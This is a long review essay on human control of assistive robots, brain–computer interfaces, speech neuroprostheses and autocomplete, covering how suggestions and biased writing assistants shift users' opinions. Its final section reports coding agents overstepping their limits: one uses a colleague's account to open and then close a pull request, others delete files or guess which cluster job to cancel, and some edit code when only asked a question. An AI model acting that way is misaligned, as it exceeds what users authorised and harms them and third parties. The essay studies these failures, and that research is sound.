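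The participants recognised that the new system was quicker, but one said they still disliked "feeling it has a mind of it's own". Participants felt more in control with blending, though their answers for the two systems were closer when Javdani and colleagues asked whether the robot had done what they wanted. Some people who preferred the new system let it do most of the work and gave only small corrections. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the new system, apparently because they wanted to reach the same object by a different route.

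Javdani and colleagues had expected people to like the faster system, because earlier studies, including Dragan and Srinivasa's, had found that people were more satisfied when tasks took less time. Later evidence is also mixed. In *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), people drove a robot with three control methods and voted for their favourite. Only one person chose the method whose help participants described as "too aggressive", though some said they might have preferred it with more practice. That method often forced people onto a shorter path, yet they took longer and gave more commands.

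*Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) found little difference in performance between shared control of a telepresence robot and a system that let users switch between manual and automatic driving. Shared control didn't significantly reduce workload, even when people had a second task. Those who preferred switching often mentioned a greater sense of control, while those who preferred sharing mentioned ease.

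Some intended users of assistive robots also choose control over ease. Collier and colleagues describe a three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries either controlled a robot arm manually or let it work by itself. The automatic arm required significantly less effort, but the people who used manual control were more satisfied at the end. Javdani and colleagues note that the two modes took about the same time. The experienced operator with quadriplegia in Zhou and colleagues' study preferred the joystick even though it was slower.

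### The feeling of being in control

Researchers call the feeling of controlling events through one's own actions the sense of agency. Collier and colleagues measured it by having 24 people use a joystick to move a robot arm to a small can, while the machine's share of the steering varied between 0 and 100%. The arm moved only when participants pushed the joystick. After each of five trials, they rated statements, including one about whether the arm had seemed to obey their will.

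People's sense of agency fell as the machine did more of the steering. Paths also became shorter, so the most efficient movements tended to be the ones in which people felt least in control (the correlation between agency and path length was 0.52). The robot had only one possible goal and always headed for the right object, so better goal inference wouldn't have prevented the loss of agency.

The loss of agency wasn't inevitable, since some trials with a high machine share combined a nearly direct path with an agency score above the neutral point. Collier and colleagues suggest measuring the angle between the user's command and the arm's movement, which was generally smaller when people felt more in control. A robot could reduce its assistance when this angle grew. But the angle also grows when the robot corrects a large slip, so doing so could remove help when the user needs it most.

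When participants could set the machine's share of control with a dial, the average setting was near 50% in slightly over half of the trials. The dial also started at 50%, and in two-thirds of trials participants didn't move it while using the arm. The average was near full automation in about a fifth of trials, and 5% of trials used no automation. So we can learn little from these figures about how much help people want, except that a sizeable minority wanted a lot even after the researchers had told them that speed didn't matter.

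Newer work suggests that people can feel in control without directly controlling a robot. In *Control Without Control* (2026), robots responded to implicit signals from their users. In one study, 11 of 15 relevant responses described feeling in control when the robot seemed to react to the person's actions or state, as did 13 of 15 in another. People didn't need an accurate idea of how the robot worked, but errors such as offering a bite of food too soon weakened the feeling. People sometimes gave conflicting reasons for liking the adaptive robot. One person praised it for being much faster, and another for moving more slowly.

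A stronger sense of control doesn't always bring greater satisfaction. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) tested assistance that adapted to the operator's emotional state during two-handed tasks. The adaptive assistance preserved operators' sense of control, but they were slightly less satisfied than with fixed assistance. The researchers attribute this to mild unpredictability while people were getting used to it.

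It also matters who decides how the robot will behave. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, described four household robots to 21 young adults, who rated how much agency they would have with each. The researchers' model of the ratings gives 3.4 out of 5 for a robot that the user steers, 2.5 for one that the user has taught to work by itself, and 1.5 for one that the manufacturer programmed to work by itself. The robots were imaginary, but the survey suggests that people might accept an override more readily if they had set the rule themselves, for example by telling the arm to ignore any push shorter than half a second.

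### Slips, substituted goals and harmful acts

The evidence is strongest for correcting slips. Downey and colleagues' brain-controlled arm and Sha and colleagues' copilot both helped people succeed more often while leaving them to decide when to grasp. Collier and colleagues found that people can feel less in control even when the machine is helping them do what they want, which is a reason to make such corrections no larger than necessary.

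Substituting another goal has much less support. Milli and colleagues' theorem permits it if the system has an accurate model of what the user wants, but Belsare and colleagues' arm pulled people towards the wrong objects when its model was wrong.

A milder version keeps the user's goal but changes how to reach it. Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017) designed a robot to guide people towards a more effective strategy, sometimes against their preference (*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*). It uses a model of how people adapt and is meant to keep their trust. That may be reasonable if the user's strategy is likely to fail. But in Javdani and colleagues' study, some participants fought the robot's choice of route even though they shared its goal.

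Preventing a collision usually corrects a slip rather than blocking a harmful act, because few people mean to drive into a wall. The preferred system in *Robot Trajectron V2* gave little help in open space and more when the robot was about to hit something or reach its predicted goal. All the participants found its level of assistance suitable. Even so, the system sometimes took control against their commands, which left 2.7% of runs unfinished.

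Blocking an act that the user fully intends is different, and the case for it comes from theory and examples. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of the toddler in the self-driving car, and Milli and colleagues use a child who accidentally switches a car to manual driving. Neither child understands what the command would do. An adult who asks for a second dose of medicine may understand this, or may have a reason that the robot doesn't know about, such as having dropped the first dose on the floor.

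In Yang and colleagues' survey, people most wanted to control the robot themselves when it was fetching medicine or preparing a snack for a child with allergies, and they ranked the fully autonomous robot last for both. So people may be least willing to accept a protective override in the tasks where it could prevent the most harm. A robot that followed OpenAI's middle course would catch a lapse of memory by warning the user, but would still respect their decision.

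## When the signal is too weak to show what the user meant

Someone steering a robot arm with a joystick can correct it when it goes the wrong way. Other users send signals so sparse or noisy that the system has to supply most of the action, and they may have to correct its mistakes through the same poor signal. Their successes are also harder to interpret, because when a cursor reaches the right button, the user may have steered it there, or the system may have supplied most of the movement after a vague hint.

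### A cursor controlled from the scalp

Lee, Lee and colleagues built a brain–computer interface that needs no surgery (*Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, 2024). A cap of 64 electrodes records EEG, and a neural network learns to tell four kinds of activity apart. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating movement from noisy measurements, converts the network's output into a cursor velocity and adapts as the user's signals drift. The work appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*.

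Three of the four participants had no motor impairment and moved their hands or feet to control the cursor. The fourth, a man paralysed from the waist down, tried to move his legs. Trying to move the left leg sent the cursor left, the right leg sent it right, and both legs sent it up. Not trying to move either leg sent it down, so he had no separate command for stopping.

EEG also picks up eye movements, and people look where they want a cursor to go. To keep the decoder from relying on gaze, the researchers trained it on a task in which the instruction "left leg" could appear anywhere on the screen. Afterwards, they could not predict eye position from the network's output.

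In the main test, participants moved the cursor from the centre of the screen to one of eight surrounding targets and held it there for half a second. A second neural network, the copilot, received the cursor's position and decoded velocity, but not the target that the participant had been told to hit. It gave each of nine possible targets (the eight plus the centre) a strength between 0 and 1. Each target then attracted the cursor like an electric charge, with a pull that grew as the cursor came closer:

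velocity = 0.6 × decoded velocity + 0.3 × combined pull of the targets

With the copilot, the paralysed man hit 3.9 times as many targets per minute and the others 2.1 times as many, according to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*. (The 2024 version gave 4.3 and 2.3.) The copilot helped most at the end of the movement. People first touched the target about as soon with or without it, but it cut the median time they then needed to settle there from 4.74 seconds to 0.05.

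### What a hit proves

The copilot had the positions of all eight targets but not which one was correct, so that information had to come from the user. Picking one of eight equally likely targets takes 3 bits of information. The cursor could move within a square about 127 times the area of one target, and picking one of 127 equally likely places takes about 7 bits. A hit with the copilot is therefore good evidence of which target the user wanted, but weak evidence that they could have placed the cursor anywhere else in the square.

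Sessions without the copilot are better evidence of the user's own control. With larger targets, the median success rate was 88% for the paralysed man and 100% for the others.

The hit rate also doesn't count wrong choices. A trial ended when the cursor had rested on the correct target for half a second or when time ran out. If the copilot held the cursor over a wrong target first, the participant lost only time, but on a web page the same pause might have activated the wrong button. The cursor took straighter paths with the copilot, so long detours were probably uncommon. Lee and colleagues note that the copilot inferred the right goal on every successful trial, but a trial counted as successful only if the cursor reached that goal.

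The copilot learned from simulated users who always wanted one of the targets. Lee and colleagues say that for a task without set goals, such as drawing, the system would reduce to an ordinary brain–computer interface. But it would first have to detect that the user wanted none of the targets, which its training did not cover. They suggest using computer vision to find the buttons on a real screen. That would supply the list of targets but would not help the copilot detect when the user wants none of them.

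### A robot arm that grasps by itself

The copilot for the robot arm acted on the arm's position and didn't try to infer a goal from the brain signal. A camera and an object-detection model located four blocks and four crosses on a table, and the user steered the arm above them. The arm picked up a block whenever it came within 2.54 cm of one, and put a block down when it came equally close to a cross. By contrast, Downey and colleagues' arm had left the grasp to the user.

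Without the copilot, users triggered a grasp by keeping the arm in roughly the same place for four seconds. The paralysed man had to move a particular block to a particular cross. According to the published paper's supplement, he succeeded in none of 32 attempts without the copilot and 10 of 32 with it. Only one of the 16 pairings of block and cross was correct, so an arm that chose at random would have succeeded about twice in 32 attempts. The man was clearly influencing the outcome, although he still failed more than two-thirds of the time. The other three users together improved from 25 of 80 to 63 of 80 with the copilot.

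He then moved four blocks to four scattered crosses in a set order. Over seven rounds, 93% of the blocks ended up on the right cross, and a round typically took about six and a half minutes. The review calls this figure a success rate, but he could correct mistakes, so a smaller share of his individual moves may have been right.

UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), the university's own account, says the participant could not complete the four-block task without help. The supplement lists unassisted attempts only for the single-block task. Still, someone who failed 32 times with one block would be very unlikely to manage four.

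In four of the seven rounds, the arm's actions depended on the direction of the man's decoded movement as well as on distance. This caused three errors: twice the arm failed to put down a block where he had steered it, and once it picked up the wrong block. In the other three rounds, the arm's actions depended on distance alone.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández points out that the study had one patient and no control group, and that its tasks weren't designed to resemble daily life. The researchers also tested two other people with paraplegia for a day each, but stopped because their attempted leg movements produced no clear signal. Even for the man who took part, nobody could train a good decoder on one day when he had severe phantom pain.

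Fernández also says the AI helps without taking control from the user. That is fair for the choice of block, but the user no longer decides whether to grasp it. This participant could at least tell the researchers when the arm did something he didn't want. Someone who could neither speak nor move would have to steer away in time, using a signal with no command for "stop".

### Seven letters and two sentences

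People speak at about 150 words a minute, but those who type with their eyes manage roughly ten, according to *Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication* (Lacosse, Tano and McNamee, 2026). Abbreviation expansion narrows the gap by letting the user type only the first letter of each word, from which a language model proposes whole sentences. The user types "h-w-t-g-o-a-p" for "he wanted to go out and play", which takes seven letters instead of 28 characters.

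The same letters also fit "how we think governs our actual perception". Anyone abbreviating either sentence would type these letters, so the model's choice depends entirely on the prior, which comes from the context and from what people usually say. In the example of the mug and the pill bottle, repeated pushes could eventually overcome the prior, but typing the same seven letters again would change nothing. Typing "he" instead of "h" would help, since it rules out "how".

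To test how much context helps, Lacosse and colleagues had language models write sentences for invented scenes, abbreviated the sentences automatically, and asked Gemini 3 Pro for five expansions of each. Another language model judged whether the meanings matched. With full context, at least one of the five expansions had the intended meaning 88% of the time, about twice the rate without context. For opening lines that people had written about photographs, the best rate was 73%, again about twice the rate without context.

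These figures probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. The context included the speaker's motive and emotion and the object the sentence was about, all of which the researchers had used to generate the sentence. A real device would have to guess these details from a camera, a microphone or the user's gaze. The abbreviations were also easier to expand than "h-w-t-g-o-a-p", because ten common words, including "to" and "and", appeared in full. Under that scheme, the sentence about perception would no longer fit. Nobody who uses a communication aid took part, and the researchers acknowledge that real users abbreviate in their own ways and make typing errors.

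The researchers also compared two ways of giving a model the context. Prompting writes the context into the prompt. Activation steering runs the model with and without the context, records the difference in its internal activity, and adds that difference while the model writes. In a smaller open model, steering the early layers worked about as well as prompting did for motive, emotion and explicitness. For objects in the scene, the best methods were prompting and steering a late layer. Steering could therefore let a device adjust the tone of its suggestions without rewriting the prompt, but the results don't show that it recovers the user's meaning better than prompting does.

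### A model of one person's speech

Another way to improve the prior is to learn how a particular person talks. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela et al., 2026) describes how its lead author, Tobias Weinberg, did this for himself. A neuro-motor disease affects his speech, and for over a decade he has communicated by typing on a phone and showing people the screen. He logged his side of every face-to-face conversation for seven months, almost 20,000 messages, and fine-tuned a language model on them. He then used its suggestions for three months in 2025.

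He accepted suggested words in 153 of 6,564 messages, or 2.3%. In 114 of those 153, he accepted everything offered. The researchers read that result as strong alignment between the model and his intent, but it excludes the messages in which he accepted nothing. During two hours at an airport, he rejected all 130 suggestions. The model did better when he was explaining his research, and it could follow his switches between English and Argentine Spanish. He rated his sense of control over his voice at 3.9 out of 5.

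Even when a user accepts a completion, it can be hard to say whether it matched their intention. Weinberg was describing a study when the model suggested "and later analyzed the themes in the responses", although it had been instructed not to introduce new ideas. He hadn't initially meant to say that, but he accepted it because it was accurate and useful.

The logging also affected what the model could learn, because Weinberg avoided swear words and dark jokes that he didn't want it to repeat. He once went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour. Before training, he and his colleagues removed more of this material so that he alone would decide when to say such things. Partly because of these choices, the model was trained on an incomplete record of how he talks.

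People often read Weinberg's screen as he typed, and some mistook the AI's grey suggestions for his own words before he had accepted them. One friend told him they now always wondered whether he or the AI was talking.

Weinberg types about 31 words a minute without suggestions, so he can retype a seven-word sentence in about 13 seconds. At ten words a minute, the same sentence takes 42 seconds. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) reports that some users manage only two words a minute, so they would need three and a half minutes. Weinberg could ignore almost everything the model offered, but these users may not be able to.

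### Speech decoded from the brain

*Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* (Maslen and Rainey, 2020) discusses speech neuroprostheses in which the user vividly imagines saying something while electrodes on the surface of the brain record from areas that control the mouth and throat. A decoder estimates the corresponding speech sounds, and a language model helps turn them into likely words.

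Suppose a patient tries to say "I can't take it". The brain activity favours "can't" over "can" by three to two, but the language model assigns "I can take it" four times the probability of "I can't take it" in the conversation. Multiplying the two gives odds of eight to three in favour of "can", or a probability of 73%, so the device says the opposite of what the patient meant.

The language model replaces garbled words with plausible ones, so the listener hears a fluent sentence without the garbling that would have shown that something had gone wrong. A device could ask the user to confirm sentences when its confidence is low, but *Prototyping Co-Control Brain–Computer Interfaces Through Brain-to-Text* finds that the confidence of current systems doesn't reliably separate correct predictions from incorrect ones.

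### Intentions that form in the act of speaking

The example assumes that the patient had a definite sentence in mind, but Maslen and Rainey argue that speakers often don't. Someone may intend to agree with a friend or dispute a point and find the words only while speaking. Even afterwards, they sometimes can't say whether the words were quite what they meant. Maslen and Rainey call these "hazy intentions". If the patient had no finished sentence in mind, there is no clear standard for judging the accuracy of the device's output.

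Maslen and Rainey contrast this with movement. If someone wants to pick up a cup, anyone can see whether the arm picked it up, and they think the user will often not care which path it took. This contrast is somewhat overstated, since some participants in Javdani and colleagues' study fought the robot's choice of route. Still, the arm can take a different route and pick up the same cup, whereas different words can change what someone has said.

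How much the argument matters depends on what the user has already supplied. Someone who types "h-w-t-g-o-a-p" must have chosen all seven words to know their first letters. Someone who imagines saying "can't" has attempted that word, so a device that outputs "can" has made a mistake. The argument applies best when the system adds words that the user hasn't begun to form, as Weinberg's model did. Even then, a vague intention rules out many completions. If a person means to agree but hasn't decided how to phrase it, a refusal is still wrong.

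Maslen and Rainey propose judging speech produced with a device by whether the user owns it instead of by its accuracy. A user owns a sentence if, on reflection and knowing that the device influenced it, they would endorse it as fitting their values, desires and beliefs, or could give other reasons for endorsing it. Accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for ownership. A user could rightly disown an intrusive thought that the device voiced word for word, and could own a better phrase than they would have found themselves, as when a friend suggests the right words.

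By this standard, Weinberg owns the sentence about analysing themes. Maslen and Rainey suggest that if someone has said and endorsed something before, that could be enough for them to own it when a device predicts it again. This is harder to apply to Weinberg's religious background, which his model sometimes included when he was introducing himself at academic events or chatting with a labmate. The details were true and came from things he had said, but he didn't want to say them to those people. To own a sentence, then, the user has to endorse both its content and saying it to this listener now.

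Users can also bear some responsibility for a sentence that isn't their own. Maslen and Rainey argue that a user who knows a device sometimes distorts speech may be responsible for letting it produce a hurtful sentence, without deserving blame for its content.

### Accepting and rejecting through a weak signal

One reply to the argument about hazy intentions is that the user can accept or reject the output. People often recognise the right words without having thought of them first, so it may not matter that the user had no exact sentence in mind. Maslen and Rainey would largely agree, since their standard is what the user would endorse, but it is difficult to ensure that users endorse the output they accept.

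People can catch a bad prediction in a text message before they send it, but continuous speech from a neuroprosthesis gives the user no draft to check. Maslen and Rainey therefore recommend a veto that stops the device mid-sentence, though the listener will already have heard the beginning. Requiring the user to approve each sentence first would be safer, but it would slow the conversation that the device is meant to restore. Hearing the device speak may also change what users think they wanted to say.

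A user may also accept a sentence only because it is close enough. Someone who communicates at two words a minute and wants to say "he wanted to go out and play" may well accept "he wanted to get out and play". Frisch and colleagues recommend recording when users settle for an inexact sentence and when they feel compelled to edit, because correcting errors can take up much of a user's time. With some single-switch systems, even one selection takes several presses. They also suggest that a system could rely less on its language model when it detects that the user is making more corrections.

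A device that asks the user to confirm its guess may misread the answer. Suppose it proposes the right sentence 70% of the time, decodes the user's "yes" or "no" correctly 90% of the time, and speaks a sentence only when it decodes a "yes". Of every 100 proposals, it speaks 63 right sentences and 3 wrong ones, so about 95% of what it says is right. If it decodes the answer correctly only 60% of the time, it speaks 42 right sentences and 12 wrong ones, so about 78% is right. At 50%, only 70% is right, the same as if it hadn't asked.

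Requiring two yeses would help. With 90% decoding accuracy and independent errors, over 99% of the spoken sentences would be right, although the device would also discard 19% of the right proposals instead of 10%. But errors may share a cause, such as pain that disrupts the signal all day or a decoder biased towards "yes", and asking the same question twice would then give false reassurance. For a decision about medical treatment, a carer could ask once whether the patient wants the treatment and once whether they want to refuse it. A biased decoder would tend to output "yes" both times, and the carer would know from the contradiction not to trust either answer.

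## Suggestions that change what the user wants to say

Even a correctly decoded "yes" shows only that the user is willing to say the sentence after seeing it. Weinberg, for example, hadn't meant to mention analysing themes until his model suggested it.

A completion that appears before the user has decided what to say can influence the decision. In the system's records, a suggestion that changed what the user wanted to say looks the same as one that predicted it.

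Recording people's answers before they see a suggestion makes it possible to tell whether they changed their answers afterward. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them, and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. If only the final answers had been recorded, each switch to the AI's answer would have looked like agreement from the start. Autocomplete records usually have this gap because they contain no first answer to compare with.

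### Essays written with a biased assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early large language model, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to one group that social media was good for society and to the other that it was bad.

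People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media was good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The assistants also affected participants' answers to a survey they took after writing. With the favourable assistant, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers.

People who finished quickly followed the assistant's view more closely, so haste explains some of the effect on the posts. But the effect remained among those who spent four to six minutes on the task. Participants also wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

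At the end of the experiment, Jakesch and colleagues also asked participants what they had thought before the task. Even these recollections differed somewhat depending on which assistant people had used, so asking users afterwards what they originally meant may not reveal their original intent either.

Two later preregistered experiments, with 2,582 participants in all, filled several gaps in this design. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes the set-up in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided. Others received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers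 had instructed to favour testing, and could accept them with the Tab key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without suggestions.

In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions came from GPT-4 and leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant continued the sentence by saying the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

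People who saw the biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than people who didn't, on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes). If half the people in a group moved one step, for instance from 3 ("not sure") to 4, the group's average would shift by half a point. In the second experiment, people who saw the suggestions moved closer to the AI's position than they had been weeks earlier, while the unaided group did not move.

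The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the suggestions, so the arguments alone don't account for the whole shift. Timing may explain part of the difference, since one group read the list before writing, while the other saw the arguments in the suggestions while working out what to write.

According to Dolan, attitudes in the first experiment shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggestions. A user who rejects every suggestion may therefore still be influenced by them. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the same was true in the first experiment, those who accepted nothing probably started further from the AI's position than average, and comparing them with unaided writers would understate the effect on them.

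About three-quarters of participants called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had affected their thinking. In the second experiment, the researchers told some people about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift.

Warnings have worked in other settings. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less persuasive in conversation when people had read that it was biased against their party. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias in a simulated medical diagnosis. This is possibly because the AI's answer in both settings stays separate from the person's own, so they can discount it, whereas someone who has been writing with an assistant would have to discount their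 own sentences. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that warnings might need to appear alongside the suggestions.

The experiments measured opinions only in the short term, so the shift may fade. They also weren't designed to identify what caused it. Williams-Ceci offers three possible explanations: people may adjust their stated opinion to match what they wrote, infer their opinion from what they wrote, or have the assistant's arguments more readily in mind. The third most easily explains the shift in people who accepted no suggestions. The first two could also apply to them, but only if the suggestions had changed the text they wrote themselves.

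### From having an idea to judging one

Studies of the writing process suggest that this happens. In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (Bhat, Agashe and colleagues, 2022), 14 amateur writers in India reviewed two films each while thinking aloud, first unaided and then with suggestions. The suggestions came from a version of GPT-2 trained on either favourable or hostile film reviews.

One writer, who had rated the film 5 out of 10, began with a mildly positive review. A run of negative suggestions convinced them that the film was bad, and they said the review "would have been more positive" without the suggestions. They had wrongly assumed that the suggestions reflected what people online thought of the film. Another writer had rated their film 8 but started by criticising its slow pace. The favourable suggestions made them feel they were being "too much of a downer", and the rest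 of the review was warmer. That may have brought the review closer to their rating, so a suggestion that changes what someone writes doesn't necessarily lead them away from what they think.

Suggestions that flatly contradicted the writer's opinion mostly caused annoyance. One writer who started out neutral became more negative in reaction to repeated praise.

In a study of 14 people, Bhat and colleagues saw no writer replace an idea they already had with a suggested one. Writers did replace their own wording, for example changing "warm and funny" to "funny and heartwarming". Those who didn't know what to say next were much more open to suggested ideas. The study is too small to show how often this happens, but it suggests that accepting a suggestion is better evidence of a prior intention when someone is halfway through a thought than when they have stopped to look for one. This is a problem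 for autocomplete because many systems make suggestions when the user pauses.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (*Reactive Writers*, 2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an opinionated assistant, replaying each session to prompt their memory. Many had stopped asking themselves what they thought and instead asked whether they agreed with the suggestion. Most people agree with far more statements than they would think of making, so this standard is much easier to meet. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Two others eventually began pressing Tab without reading the whole sentence.

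Participants felt in control because they could always reject or edit the suggested text, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant suggested. Some found it hard to think of their own ideas while a suggested sentence was on the screen. One participant typed quickly to stop the assistant from interrupting.

The researchers then analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. The median writer with an assistant took about a quarter of their text from it but finished only about 10% sooner, probably because reading suggestions used up much of the time saved on typing. The odds that people wrote about a topic were four times as high if they saw at least one suggestion on it. Counting only the text they typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high.

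Some of that association may reflect the person's influence on the suggestions, because a language model continues whatever the person has started. Someone who brings up bullying will get suggestions about bullying. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more convincing. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while people with the favourable one wrote more about connecting with others around the world.

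### Would ordinary autocomplete do the same?

The researchers deliberately biased the assistant in all these writing experiments, so ordinary autocomplete may have a much smaller effect. Early trials of the 2023 experiment support this. The model had an instruction only at the start of the text, and its suggestions switched sides when a writer argued strongly for the opposite view. To maintain the bias, Jakesch and colleagues had to insert another instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. An ordinary assistant has no such instruction, so its suggestions would probably follow the view of a writer who had already taken a side and have more influence on someone who hadn't.

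Ordinary models have biases too. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models by asking them to improve people's social media posts on contested subjects while preserving their voice and meaning. One of Google's Gemma models made posts more favourable to every subject tested except atheism, and the other models showed broadly similar patterns. In a simulated social network where an AI altered the opinions that users saw, small biases could add up to a much larger shift in average opinion.

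In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The models changed the meaning significantly even when told to correct only the grammar. When correcting one essay, a model changed the student's claim that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" to a claim that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

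Both studies concern editing, which gives a model more freedom than finishing a sentence does, and they measured changes in text rather than beliefs. So it remains unclear how much ordinary autocomplete changes opinions. But even if an assistant had no overall bias, a user's acceptance of a suggestion would be weak evidence that they already intended to say it. Suppose an assistant suggested praise to half of a film's undecided reviewers and criticism to the other half. The average review might stay the same, but the assistant would have influenced what many of the reviewers said.

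### Persuasion by other texts

People also change their minds after reading an editorial or talking to a friend. Hackenburg and Margetts (2025) report in *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* that chatbots can persuade people too. Autocomplete might therefore be just another influence, and often a welcome one. One participant in *Reactive Writers* said they wouldn't have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the suggestions, which may have improved their essay.

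Suggestions differ from other texts that influence people, but only in degree. The suggestions had more effect than the same AI's arguments in a list, and readers of an editorial usually know that its author is trying to persuade them. But a friend's remark can also influence people without their noticing. The comparison with other texts is a good reason to doubt that every change of mind caused by a suggestion harms the user.

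The acceptance rate is not a reliable measure of how well a system predicts users' intentions, because a suggestion may change what the user wants to say. Similarly, a reader's agreement with an article doesn't prove that the article predicted the reader's opinion, since the article may have persuaded them.

### Learning from accepted suggestions

The mistake matters more when a system learns from its users' choices, because its own suggestions cause some of those choices. In an invented example, a hundred people are reviewing the same film. Thirty already mean to praise the acting, thirty mean to criticise it, and forty haven't decided. Without suggestions, half of the undecided would praise the acting. Now suppose the system suggests praise to everyone, and thirty of the undecided accept.

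| Reviewers | Praise without suggestions | Praise with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 who mean to praise | 30 | 30 |
| 40 undecided | 20 | 30 |
| 30 who mean to criticise | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 60 |

The acceptance rate is 60%, but only half of the sixty people who accepted the suggestion had meant to praise the acting before they saw it. A model trained on the finished reviews would learn that 60% of people praise the acting, when the figure without suggestions is 50%. A model trained only on accepted suggestions would do worse, since its training data would contain sixty examples of praise and none of criticism.

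Suppose the designers show a suggestion only if the model gives it a probability above 55%. The system should not suggest praise if that probability is estimated from what people write unaided, but it should if the estimate comes from the finished reviews. If it does, 60 of the next hundred people will again write praise, which makes the estimate look accurate.

Jakesch and colleagues expect such a loop to make future models even more opinionated. In this example, the bias persists but doesn't grow, because each new group starts with the same intentions. It would grow if the suggestions changed people's opinions for long enough that more of the next group started out intending to praise the acting. The 2026 experiments don't show whether the shift lasts that long.

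Some code-completion systems also learn from rejections and edits, but this corrects only part of the problem. The thirty critics reject the praise, so the system can learn from them. The ten people who would otherwise have criticised the acting, however, accept the suggestion without editing it, so their reviews show no sign of its influence.

To measure prediction separately from influence, a designer needs text from people who saw no suggestions. Bhat and colleagues tested their film-review models this way in 2022. At each word of reviews that people had written unaided, they counted how many of the model's next words matched the writer's. The average was only about 0.3 matching words. This measure is strict because it excludes phrases the writer would have considered just as good as their own, but the model can't raise its score by changing the writer's mind.

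## Doing more than was asked: permission and coding agents

A coding agent can understand exactly what its user wants and still do something the user never permitted. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut real coding sessions off partway through and had a second AI write the rest of the user's messages. In one session, the user asked the agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to open a pull request, but the server rejected the user's credentials. The agent had found a colleague's account, so it opened the pull request under her name. The user objected that this would notify her team and credit her with the work, and asked whether the agent could close the request or the user should do it. The agent used the colleague's account again to close it.

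The agent had the right goal throughout, but it overreached, meaning it acted outside the authorised scope while trying to serve the user's goal. The user hadn't permitted it to use that account and had no right to give that permission, because the account belonged to someone else. Better goal inference wouldn't have helped, because the agent could know what the user wanted without knowing whose account it could use.

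### Three vague requests

Anthropic instructs the classifier that checks Claude Code's actions not to treat a request to clean up branches as permission to delete a batch of them, although someone who types "clean up old branches" presumably expects some to be deleted. A more generous reading would let the agent delete merged branches from the user's own machine, but neither reading would let it delete branches from the shared server.

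Agents also differ in how far they take such requests. *Overeager Coding Agents* tested four agents on the same tidying task. Each kept a different set of files, and three deleted an old settings file of a kind that often holds passwords.

Another case in Anthropic's incident log began with the request "cancel my job", where a job is a program running on a shared cluster of computers. The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name, and tried to delete it. The user had clearly asked for a cancellation, but the agent was guessing which job they meant. A similar name is some evidence of which job they meant but much weaker evidence that the job is theirs, and the word "my" limits the permission to the user's own jobs. Clusters generally record who started each job, so the agent could probably have checked. If the user had only one job running, the agent could have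 cancelled it without asking, but if they had several, it should have asked which one.

The classifier's instructions treat "Can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. People often phrase requests as questions ("can you pass the salt?"), so an agent that starts work straight away is making an understandable guess. But if the agent answers first, a user who wants the fix only has to reply "yes, go ahead", whereas acting first can go badly wrong. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape format. The agent took this for a complaint and changed the document to the squarer 4:3 format, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in 16:9 landscape.

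Lim and Neo found similar behaviour when their simulated users only asked questions. One asked Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, why a program carried on silently after a failure. The agent agreed with the implied criticism and edited three files, adding a change nobody had requested. When asked how feasible a change was, DeepSeek V4 Pro made the change.

### Implied permission in law

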